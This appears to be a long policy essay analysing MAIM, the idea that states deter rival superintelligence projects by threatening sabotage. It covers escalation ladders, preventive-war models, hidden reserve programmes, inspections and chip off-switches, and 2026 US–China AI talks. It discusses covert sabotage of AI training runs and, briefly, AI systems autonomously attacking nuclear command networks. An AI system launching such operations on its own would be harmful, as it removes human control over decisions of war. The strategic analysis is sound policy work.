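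A rival's deadline for striking depends on how soon a superintelligence could protect its owner. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* rates the chance that AI could undo nuclear deterrence higher than Fearon does, arguing that the attacker could answer each new countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next. But it estimates that this would take two to five years from the time a country gained a sufficient lead in AI. On that estimate, a rival would keep a usable missile force for years after the other side built a superintelligence, so it would not have to strike in the last week before that happened.

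Protection against hackers might come much sooner, since better software needs no new factories. The threatening state would then lose its mildest options first, leaving only the severe ones. It would also have reason to keep its nuclear forces on higher alert, which the same essay lists among a defender's options. Higher alert makes a disarming strike harder but gives leaders less time to check whether a warning is false.

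### From expecting an attack to provoking one

If Washington believes that Beijing would sabotage an American intelligence recursion, it can hold back, which is what MAIM is meant to achieve. It can also go ahead and try to lower the risk of sabotage by hiding the project, speeding it up or attacking first, but each of these gives Beijing more to fear.

Hiding the project means tightening security, spreading the work over more sites and disguising what the chips are doing. China then has less evidence. In the earlier example of hidden bids, the suspect stayed honest and nobody attacked as long as the watching state had more than a 60 percent chance of finding proof of a real bid. If secrecy cuts that chance from 70 to 40 percent, the watching state has to start attacking on suspicion.

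A developer that hurries leaves less time for sabotage. Suppose a project takes 12 months and China has a 10 percent chance each month of stopping it. Over the full 12 months, China has a 72 percent chance of success, which is just enough to deter a bid for the modest prize considered earlier, if a failed bid brings no further punishment. If the developer skips safety tests and finishes in six months, China's chance falls to 47 percent, which is too low to deter the bid. Skipping the tests also makes an accident more likely, and the danger of an accident is one of China's original reasons to interfere.

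Developers already hurry without any threat of sabotage. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reports that outside testers commonly get a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better safety procedures and partly to competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind also state in their policies that they may relax safeguards if others do.

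*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe won't slow the two sides down, however large the catastrophe. "Preemption" here means deploying before a rival, not attacking it. If the disaster would strike both countries whichever of them caused it, its size doesn't affect the comparison between going first and coming second, so the fear of coming second decides whether a country rushes. This holds only for a country that expects its rival to rush anyway. If the rival would otherwise wait, a country that rushes creates a danger that would not have existed, and its leaders have to weigh that against the prize. A threat of sabotage that kept the rival waiting would therefore also make the fear of catastrophe a reason to wait.

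A government that can neither hide its project nor finish it quickly may attack first. To prevent sabotage, it would have to disable the rival's military forces that would carry it out, including their hackers, communications and perhaps missile bases. That would look much more like the start of a war than an attack on a data centre would.

Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. They add that a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to automate its nuclear decisions, with the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

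The country making the bid could stop this spiral at any stage by giving up the bid. That is a fair defence of MAIM, because a country with no secret project has little reason to hurry. But it may still have reason to hide, because in the earlier example of false alarms, a country that held back still had a one-in-ten chance of being attacked. It would want to protect its ordinary data centres too, and its rival could not easily distinguish this from preparation for a bid.

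### Promises that a stronger state cannot make

The spiral starts from fear and poor information. "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, describes the commitment problem, a cause of war that remains even when both sides know everything. Because war brings losses to both sides, two rational governments should prefer a settlement that gives each what it could expect from fighting, without those losses. But if one is about to become much stronger, it cannot credibly promise to keep to such a settlement, because both know it will do better by demanding more once it has the strength. The other may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

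In Fearon's model, two states divide something of value in every period, and either can start a war in which the winner takes all of it for good. The declining state attacks now if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war today, *p*₂ is its chance after the shift in power, *c* is what war costs the declining state, and δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. The most the rising state can offer is everything in dispute until the shift happens. If that is worth less to the declining state than its present chance of winning a war, no offer can prevent one.

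Let δ be 0.9, so that permanently holding everything in dispute is worth 10 times as much as holding it for one period. The rising state has a 50 percent chance of winning today.

| Rising state's chance of winning after the shift | The declining state attacks now if war costs it less than |
|---|---|
| 55% | Never attacks |
| 57% | 1.3 |
| 60% or more | 4 |

A sceptic who expects AI to raise the rival's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent has no reason to fight, even if war costs nothing. A believer in winner-take-all expects that chance to rise to 95 percent or more, and will fight if the cost of war is below 4.

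The threshold stops at 4 because that is the most a state can gain by fighting instead of giving in, before subtracting its losses from the war. Fighting gives it an even chance of 10, or 5 on average. Even if giving in eventually leaves it with nothing, it still gets one last period of concessions, worth 1.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning rose from 50 to 60 percent in five equal steps, the declining state would have no reason to fight at any of them, because the rising state could compensate it each time. Robert Powell showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that several apparently different explanations of war all depend on a large, rapid shift in power. Under the winner-take-all belief, the shift is large, rapid and also permanent. A government that holds this belief expects to lose nearly everything within months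 of a rival's success, with no time for a series of compromises.

Nuclear weapons are also a strong reason for restraint in the model. If war would mean a loss of more than 4, the declining state would rather give in than fight, however large the shift. A full nuclear war would destroy everything in dispute, a loss of at least 10. The commitment problem is therefore more likely to lead to covert sabotage or a limited strike than to a war both sides know will be nuclear. This conclusion is weaker if leaders think domination would be worse than losing everything in dispute, for example because it would end their state. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think leaders could take such a risk again, especially if they could see that the other side's AI was in an intelligence explosion.

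MAIM answers part of this problem well. Since a dominant state's promises are worthless, it would have both countries hold back from becoming dominant and enforce that with sabotage instead of trust. If it works, *p*₂ never rises far above *p*₁. But it has to keep the rise small enough. In the table, a rise to 55 percent gives no reason to fight, while a rise to 60 percent gives a strong one. Research that stays just below the red line could produce the larger rise.

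### When leaders would choose a preventive attack

The commitment problem can make an attack rational, but not every shift in power leads to war. Burdette and Demelash studied when AGI would tempt leaders to attack. According to the passages that Import AI quotes, the temptation depends on four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well the available kinds of preventive action would work
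- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because it will attack or because it will make excessive demands once it is stronger

The second and third are the chance of success and the cost in the attack rule used earlier. The fourth helps explain why a country may let another overtake it without attacking. If its leaders expect the stronger rival to leave them alone, they expect little harm from even a large shift in power.

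Burdette and Demelash count explosive growth and rapid change, along with a decisive and lasting advantage, among the expectations that make an attack most likely. An attack is less likely if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind has time to catch up.

Leaders who believe in AGI's power would strike first only if they also thought that the shift in power would leave them "at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction", that force could prevent it, and that using force would not start a general war that would destroy them anyway. If each of these three beliefs had an even chance of being held and they were independent, leaders would hold all three only one time in eight. The beliefs probably aren't independent, since a frightened government may persuade itself of all three together.

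*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyzes three scenarios for preventive military action and reports that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

Burdette and Demelash find that a country with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than a country facing someone else's monopoly, even though the latter has more to lose. The attack rule may explain why. Under that rule, an attack is worthwhile if its chance of working, times the chance that the rival will otherwise succeed, times the loss if the rival does succeed, exceeds what the country would lose by attacking.

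| | Chance the attack works | Chance the rival succeeds if left alone | Loss if it does | Loss the attack prevents | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country behind, facing a bid | 50% | 30% | 1,000 | 150 | 200 |
| Country that already has AGI | 80% | 70% | 300 | 168 | 100 |

In these invented figures, the country that is behind has much more at stake than a country with a monopoly on AGI, but it holds back because it is unsure the leader's bid for AGI will succeed and would have to attack a stronger opponent. The country with the monopoly attacks because it has seen what AGI can do and can use it to make the attack cheaper and more reliable. A commentary from LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, likewise argues that the first country with AGI might be able to defeat all the others at once, and so have an incentive to attack before they develop it too.

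This finding is both reassuring and damaging for MAIM. If the country that is behind will probably not attack, the leader has less reason to hide, hurry or strike first, which makes the standoff more stable in a crisis. But the leader also has less reason to fear sabotage, which was supposed to prevent its bid. An attack is relatively more likely after a bid has succeeded, when MAIM has already failed.

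The study's remedy illustrates this conflict. To lower the risk of attack, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress towards AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour a more resilient AI industry, and the means to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They present these measures as a way for the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

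Hardening missile silos made nuclear deterrence stronger and more stable because it protected the forces that would retaliate. Hardening data centres also makes a first strike less attractive, but MAIM depends on those data centres staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

### The ambiguous years before AGI

The political scientist Sarah Kreps places the danger earlier, in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone". In this period, everyone knows that powerful AI is coming, but no government knows how far its rivals have got, what they intend or what they would fight over. Such uncertainty drives the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. Kreps's example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated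 crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while each was deeply unsure about the other.

Kreps concludes that a fast and open advance to AGI could be safer than a slow and secretive one. She sees mature AGI partly as a forecasting tool. If rival governments simulated crises using shared assumptions, they might at least agree on how each side would interpret a blockade or sanctions. She acknowledges that a state that opens its projects while its rival conceals its own may put itself at a disadvantage.

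MAIM would prolong the period that Kreps considers most dangerous. It is meant to delay superintelligence for some years, during which both countries would work close to the red line and watch each other for signs of crossing it. MAIM's supporters could reply that the harm comes from ambiguity rather than the passage of time, and that the inspections and talks they propose would reduce that ambiguity. Kreps's case also assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and similar signs. The evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models suggests that governments relying on these signs can miss most of an acceleration.

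Brundage takes the opposite view of speed. He thinks the pace and complexity of change make international crises likely, and that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Both arguments are compatible with the idea that a fast advance is most dangerous when outsiders cannot see it. A race between two states that both fear sabotage would be fast and hidden.

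### Accidents that look like attacks

In the spring of 2026, a false intelligence report nearly led to a confrontation between the United States and China. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts the case from a CNN report of 18 September. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce the intelligence report, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

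Biddle tells the story to argue that people worry too much about rogue AI and too little about how armies use the AI they have. It also bears on MAIM, because the military began preparing to use force against a nuclear power over a single cargo, which mattered far less than a bid for superintelligence would. An agency watching for such a bid would have more data to process and less time, and would probably use AI to cope with both. But preparing an interception is not the same as ordering one, and one near miss can't show how often people would fail to catch such errors.

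A malfunction could also be mistaken for an attack. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, September 2026) described proposals from two members of a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network, or launched a cyber operation on its own, might leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

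Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so the two governments don't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

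Jiang is particularly concerned that automated defences could start an exchange that escalates before anyone understands how it began. One country's system might respond to suspicious activity, and the other's might take the response for an attack and retaliate. He proposes a military hotline for AI incidents so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

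The existing hotline gives little cause for optimism. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days or longer. Neither government has publicly endorsed the new proposals, although Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

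MAIM would make these safeguards harder to use. A hotline helps only if the government receiving the call can believe it, and a covert saboteur would also say "that was an accident." If both governments prepare to degrade each other's training runs in ways that resemble software errors, each has reason to suspect sabotage behind every real error. Jiang's suggested protection for energy systems would also conflict with MAIM's escalation ladder, which includes attacks on the power plants supplying data centres.

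Covert preparation is itself risky because hackers usually have to break into a project's networks long before they sabotage it. An American company that found Chinese software in its power supply would not know whether it was there to stop a recursion or to black out a region at the start of a war over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues describe the reverse danger, in which a country enters a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems. Both governments could then expect to win. The Brookings and Fudan proposals would at least rule out the worst case, an attack on nuclear command systems that no human had ordered, and neither side would have to give up MAIM to accept them.

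### Whether the danger comes from the threat or the race

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do about poor visibility, that these dangers belong to any race to superintelligence. They argue that rational states without cooperative measures will escalate whether or not anyone has theorized about it. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer open preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, MAIM's proposals would make this danger more orderly. They also note that mutual assured destruction has lasted even though reality often strained its assumptions.

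The reply succeeds against the commitment problem, because a state about to become dominant would be unable to bind its later self even if nobody had proposed MAIM. The same is true of Kreps's ambiguity and a monopolist's temptation to attack, which would also exist without MAIM. An escalation ladder that both sides understood could also keep a government from mistaking a maiming attack for the start of a war.

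The reply is less successful against the incentive to finish first. Any race rewards speed, but the threat of sabotage gives a country that fears attack another reason to hurry and to hide its work. The reply also doesn't resolve the conflict over vulnerability. Each government could otherwise reduce the value of a first strike by making its data centres harder to attack, but MAIM requires it to leave them exposed and trust its rival to attack only in response to a real bid for AI dominance.

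How much these additional dangers matter depends on what would happen without a policy of sabotage. IAPS distinguishes the original proposal's claim that mutual sabotage is already the default between AI powers from its claim that states should try to make it more stable. If the first claim is true, the threat exists anyway and better rules can only help. But Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely, and Mazarr sees neither side thinking in these terms so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese officials, by most accounts, see a gradual contest with no approaching moment of strategic defeat. On that evidence, a government that announced a policy of sabotage now would create much of the danger it meant to manage.

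This could change quickly if one country visibly approached an intelligence recursion and the other's leaders believed they were about to lose for good. Hendrycks and Khoja's case would then be much stronger, because both sides would be considering attacks with or without a doctrine. But by then the two governments would have only weeks or months to agree on the rules meant to keep them from striking first.

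## What the threat could add to a negotiated arrangement

Washington and Beijing could settle such rules earlier, in a written arrangement that states what each side has given up. The threat of sabotage would then only have to enforce those commitments. Hendrycks and colleagues think an agreement without such a threat would fail. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that a halt to AI development would rule out, and that neither side could check on the other's secret work, so some states would break their word and start an intelligence recursion.

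An agreement would also strengthen the threat. If a government sabotages a project that its rival had promised not to start, it can more easily justify the attack to other countries, so it has less to lose by attacking. The two sides could also promise to leave permitted projects alone. Without that promise, each side would gain much less from restraint, because its rival might attack its permitted projects anyway.

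### The upkeep measures

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the superpowers had to maintain nuclear deterrence deliberately, and they propose several measures to maintain MAIM. Each measure supports a different part of the argument.

A clear escalation ladder supports premise 6, that the standoff does not reward striking first. On the proposed ladder, making chips fail more often is covert sabotage, and deleting code is overt sabotage, one step higher. If both governments know the steps, an American official whose chips keep failing can tell that the attack is near the bottom of the ladder and respond in proportion.

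The ladder also supports premise 4, that the threatening side would act, because the target can see that its rival has left itself room to escalate. But the target can also use the ladder to prepare for the next step. If a laboratory expects its code to be deleted after its chips start failing, it will copy the code elsewhere at the first chip failures. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on the order of the steps without describing the methods.

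Placing data centres in remote areas makes an attack less deadly, just as the superpowers kept missile silos away from cities. This supports premise 4 by reducing what the attacker would lose by carrying out the threat. In the earlier comparison of attacks, a missile strike was worthwhile only if the rival's bid was more than 57 percent likely to succeed. If a remote location halves the attacker's losses, that threshold falls to 29 percent. The lower threshold makes the threat easier to believe, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely. In the example of false alarms, a single alarm meant about a 30 percent chance of a real bid, which would now justify a strike.

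A pact against hardening supports premise 3, that sabotage can stop or delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues model it on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and argue that even rumours of hardening could frighten a rival. The treaty limited each superpower to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Monitoring worked fairly well because a national missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build. American satellites found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, although Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989.

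An AI pact could ban buried data centres and missile defences around the largest clusters of chips, since satellites have a good chance of detecting both. It could hardly ban saved copies of a model or good cybersecurity. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their models from terrorists and disloyal employees, but not so well that the strongest states can't get in. Many of the precautions that work against terrorists and disloyal employees also work against those states.

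The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. Six months would be adequate warning for a ban on burying data centres, because construction takes years, but it might be far too long for a ban on starting a recursion. The country that gave notice could prepare openly and finish soon after the notice period ended.

Inspections support premise 5, that each side can see the other's bid in time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, which allows member countries to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. Inspectors would distinguish a recursion from a data centre that only serves customers, so a worried government would not have to sabotage both.

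Human inspectors might also learn valuable secrets, so the proposal includes AI inspectors. Software would examine a facility's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a forbidden model. Both governments would have to trust that software. The United States would have to open its most valuable code to a program that China had helped to write, or at least to check. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that developers should claim to have hidden backdoors in their models to discourage thieves. A company under inspection could reasonably suspect that the inspection software had a hidden backdoor.

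Joint off-switches support premises 3 and 4, because a government could stop a project without missiles or hackers. One possible design would adapt a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for controlling smuggled chips. Each chip would need a new cryptographic signature at regular intervals to keep running. If chips in both countries needed signatures from both governments, either government could shut down the other's clusters by withholding its signature.

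It is difficult to decide who should control the switch. If China could switch off American chips by itself, it could cripple much of the American AI industry at the start of a war over Taiwan, which would give it a strong incentive to strike first. If both governments had to agree, a country making a bid would refuse. A possible compromise is to let either government press a switch that stops both countries' chips. That would discourage careless use, although a country with a large secret programme would lose less by pressing it.

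### Whether the threat needs what it is supposed to obtain

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of a maiming attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. In MIRI's critique, David Abecassis objects that this is circular. A state can deter its rival from crossing a red line only if it can detect the crossing. If it needs inspections to do so, it cannot obtain them by threatening to respond to a violation.

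The one way out Abecassis sees is to threaten something other than the secret project, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. The trigger could then be a refusal to admit inspectors, which is easy to observe. But he considers such a threat unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. He adds that a government would have to scrutinise extremely carefully anything it learned from a rival it had forced to admit inspectors.

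Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states won't hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. A government that fears sabotage can make it less likely by showing that it isn't making a bid. They call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation" and expect verification to gradually supplement spying.

The earlier example of hidden bids supports this reply. The watching state had only a 40 percent chance of finding proof of a real bid, so when it found none, it still attacked 75 percent of the time. The suspect lost 50 in each attack, so even an honest country could expect to lose 37.5. If inspections raised the chance of finding proof above 60 percent, nobody would bid or attack. An honest country would benefit from inspections as long as the secrets they exposed were worth less than 37.5 to it.

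Abecassis's circle is therefore not completely closed. A threat based on imperfect intelligence can make an honest country want to clear its name. But it does so only because the watching state is ready to attack on suspicion, the danger that inspections are supposed to remove. The two governments would have to avoid a mistaken attack until inspections were working.

Inspections also have to be much better if each side believes the winner takes all. In the example, a successful bid was worth 100. If it is worth 1,000, a secret bid remains worthwhile unless the chance of finding proof exceeds 94 percent.

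Negotiators can offer rewards as well as threats. Abecassis suggests combining deterrence with inducements and credible promises to share the benefits of AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists transparency and technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that can make the status quo more attractive than an attack. Washington might, for example, relax some chip controls in return for inspections. China would then have a reason to admit inspectors even if it doubted that the United States would attack, and more to lose by breaking the agreement.

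### Two signatures and two reserve programmes

Suppose both governments sign an arrangement that bans fully autonomous AI research, requires each country to declare its large data centres, and puts off-switches on the chips inside them. Both still privately expect whoever reaches AGI first to win, and each suspects the other of cheating. Each therefore keeps a reserve programme, with a secret data centre, a copy of the country's best model and a small team that could start the banned research at short notice.

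If each reserve had the computing power of 50,000 H100 chips, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. Such a site would draw roughly 70 megawatts, or about one eight-hundredth of the capacity of all American data centres. A satellite could photograph the building, but an analyst would have little reason to single it out.

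Governments have kept this kind of secret before. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the year of the ABM Treaty, and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. The convention required no routine inspections, and Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

How well the measures work depends on where a government starts its recursion.

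| Measure | Recursion at a declared data centre | Recursion at the secret reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation ladder | Warns the government what will follow | No effect until the rival finds the site |
| Remote location | Makes a strike less deadly | No effect if the site is near a city |
| Pact against hardening | Keeps the site open to attack | The government can ignore it |
| Inspections | Probably detect the recursion | Miss it, unless records show missing chips |
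| Joint off-switch | Stops the chips | Does not reach the chips |

The arrangement would thus work well against an open breakout. Inspectors would notice if thousands of AI systems began designing their successors, and the other government could stop the chips within hours, so a government that expected this would have little reason to try.

The reserve is much harder to catch. While idle, it breaks the rule on declaring data centres but does not cross MAIM's main red line, because nobody is running a recursion. Chip records are the best hope of finding it. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 percent of each country's chips. If the United States has the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the missing 1 percent is enough for two reserves. If China has one million, the missing 1 percent would supply only a fifth of one, so a Chinese reserve would be easier to find.

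Tracking the chips' locations would add little. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that calculate their location from how long signals take to reach several landmarks. The method is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to detect a chip smuggled into another country but not one moved to a secret building in the same region.

Even so, the arrangement forces a cheating government to work on a small scale. The reserve has about 5 percent as many chips as a data centre with a million H100s. If developers need six times less computing power each year for the same result, the reserve needs about 20 months to match what the larger site could do when the two governments signed. Defectors, spies and chip records could expose it during that time. If the chance of exposing it is even each year, it is about 69 percent over the 20 months.

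That falls just short of the 71 percent needed to deter a bid for the modest prize, even if the rival always responds to a discovery and always succeeds. Deterring a bid for the enormous prize would require 98 percent. The measures would therefore make a secret bid slow and risky, but a government that firmly believed the winner takes all might still attempt one.

It might also use the reserve only for the early stages. The team could develop and test automated researchers in secret, then copy them to the large declared data centres for the final months. Inspectors might detect the change and the rival could use the off-switch, but they would have much less time to act than if the whole project had taken place at declared sites.

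Discovery might not lead to sabotage either. To prove the American reserve existed, Beijing might have to expose a spy or a hacked network, and it would also invite questions about its own reserve. Chinese leaders might prefer to corrupt the American project quietly, or start their own recursion before Washington could react.

The reserves do have one advantage, which is that a government able to resume the race quickly has less to fear from signing, and its rival gains less by cheating. Abraham and colleagues' "grim trigger" relies on the same ability to return to racing after a violation. The ABM Treaty allowed each superpower a small missile defence, and an AI arrangement could similarly allow each country a small reserve that inspectors could visit. Each government would still have to worry that the other had a second, undeclared reserve.

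### Four alternatives

Abecassis would instead deal with the reserves by moving the red line back to chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. He wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, whereas MAIM is meant to stop only the most dangerous stage of development.

This would make the reserve itself a serious violation. If the limit were 10,000 H100s at one site, a reserve five times as large would exceed it before anyone started a recursion, and the rival could act earlier. To stay within the limit, a government would have to split its reserve across five sites, each of which would need almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations. A limit on manufacturing would stop the reserves from growing but would not remove chips a government had hidden before it signed.

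The earlier line makes both countries give up many uses of AI that would otherwise be permitted, so the arrangement is less valuable to them. If its value falls from 50 to 40, the chance of sabotage needed to deter a bid for the modest prize rises from 71 to 86 percent. Abecassis's proposal is therefore better than MAIM only if the earlier line makes violations easier to detect and stop by enough to make up for this loss.

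Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They could also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather more intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its AI industry and the rest of society more resilient. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

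Under this strategy, a reserve programme would not violate any agreement, because neither country would have agreed to stop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to develop gradually, so that no secret project could suddenly decide the contest. If both governments came to share this view, they would have less reason to build reserves. But if they still believed the winner takes all, a promise not to attack would remove one of the main risks of trying to win.

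Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would also rely on resilience. A Chinese breakout from a reserve would be less dangerous if the United States could absorb an attack and counter China's new weapons. In the threshold formula, resilience reduces the value of winning rather than making a bid more likely to fail. Without a threat of sabotage, however, a government has reason to hold back only if winning is worth no more to it than the arrangement, so resilience would have to make winning worth very little.

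In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are closely connected and often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant products and help cover compliance costs, while companies outside the cartel could lose access to valuable markets.

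In this form, the cartel would do little about the reserves, because a recursion is neither clearly military nor clearly civilian. Its members could extend the idea by allowing automated AI research only on specially marked hardware. Any engineer who saw such research running on ordinary chips would then know it was a violation. The threat of exclusion would also help deter a company that automated its research for profit, which could lose customers without any government attacking it. But a government seeking dominance through a secret laboratory would have less reason to care about lost sales.

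MAIM conflicts with Mazarr's strategy and with AGI Rideout because it requires the largest AI projects to remain vulnerable, while the other two strategies would protect them. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice while Beijing relied on MAIM, China would see its threat of sabotage weakening and might conclude that an American bid was about to begin.

Both governments could agree to put hospitals, nuclear command systems and most ordinary data centres off limits, and leave only the clusters large enough for a major recursion open to sabotage. But they cannot threaten to sabotage those clusters while also promising never to attack them. Which they choose depends on whether leaders see a sudden bid for dominance or a surprise attack as the greater danger, and the belief that the first to reach AGI wins makes them fear both.

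### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The official record includes no agreement on any of these measures. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists an AI Dialogue to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. The two governments planned the next exchange for November and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

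The American record of the visit is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Both governments announced the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This changed the vocabulary but placed no limit on superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit.

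On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected the dialogue to lead the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models and create a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

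Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. It was their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

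American officials described more agreement than this. The next day Trump said he and Xi would do "joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account contains neither agreement, although both are compatible with Xi's remark about human control.

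Nothing in these records mentions sabotage, a ban on intelligence recursions or an agreement to hold back from superintelligence. The rule Bessent described would allow a maiming attack as long as a human ordered it. The incident channel comes closest to one of the upkeep measures, because the two governments could use it to explain an attack or accident and perhaps to discuss an escalation ladder. Sharing test methods might help them agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, but neither side would learn from it what the other's laboratories were doing with unreleased models.

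Both governments also continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He added that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

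The AI Dialogue could take up firmer commitments. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"; Gilad Abiri, 2026) proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Rules on releases would not cover a laboratory's internal automated research, where MAIM's main red line lies. The commentary, published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, still gave November as the date of the dialogue's next session. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff reductions and the future of their trade truce still to settle.
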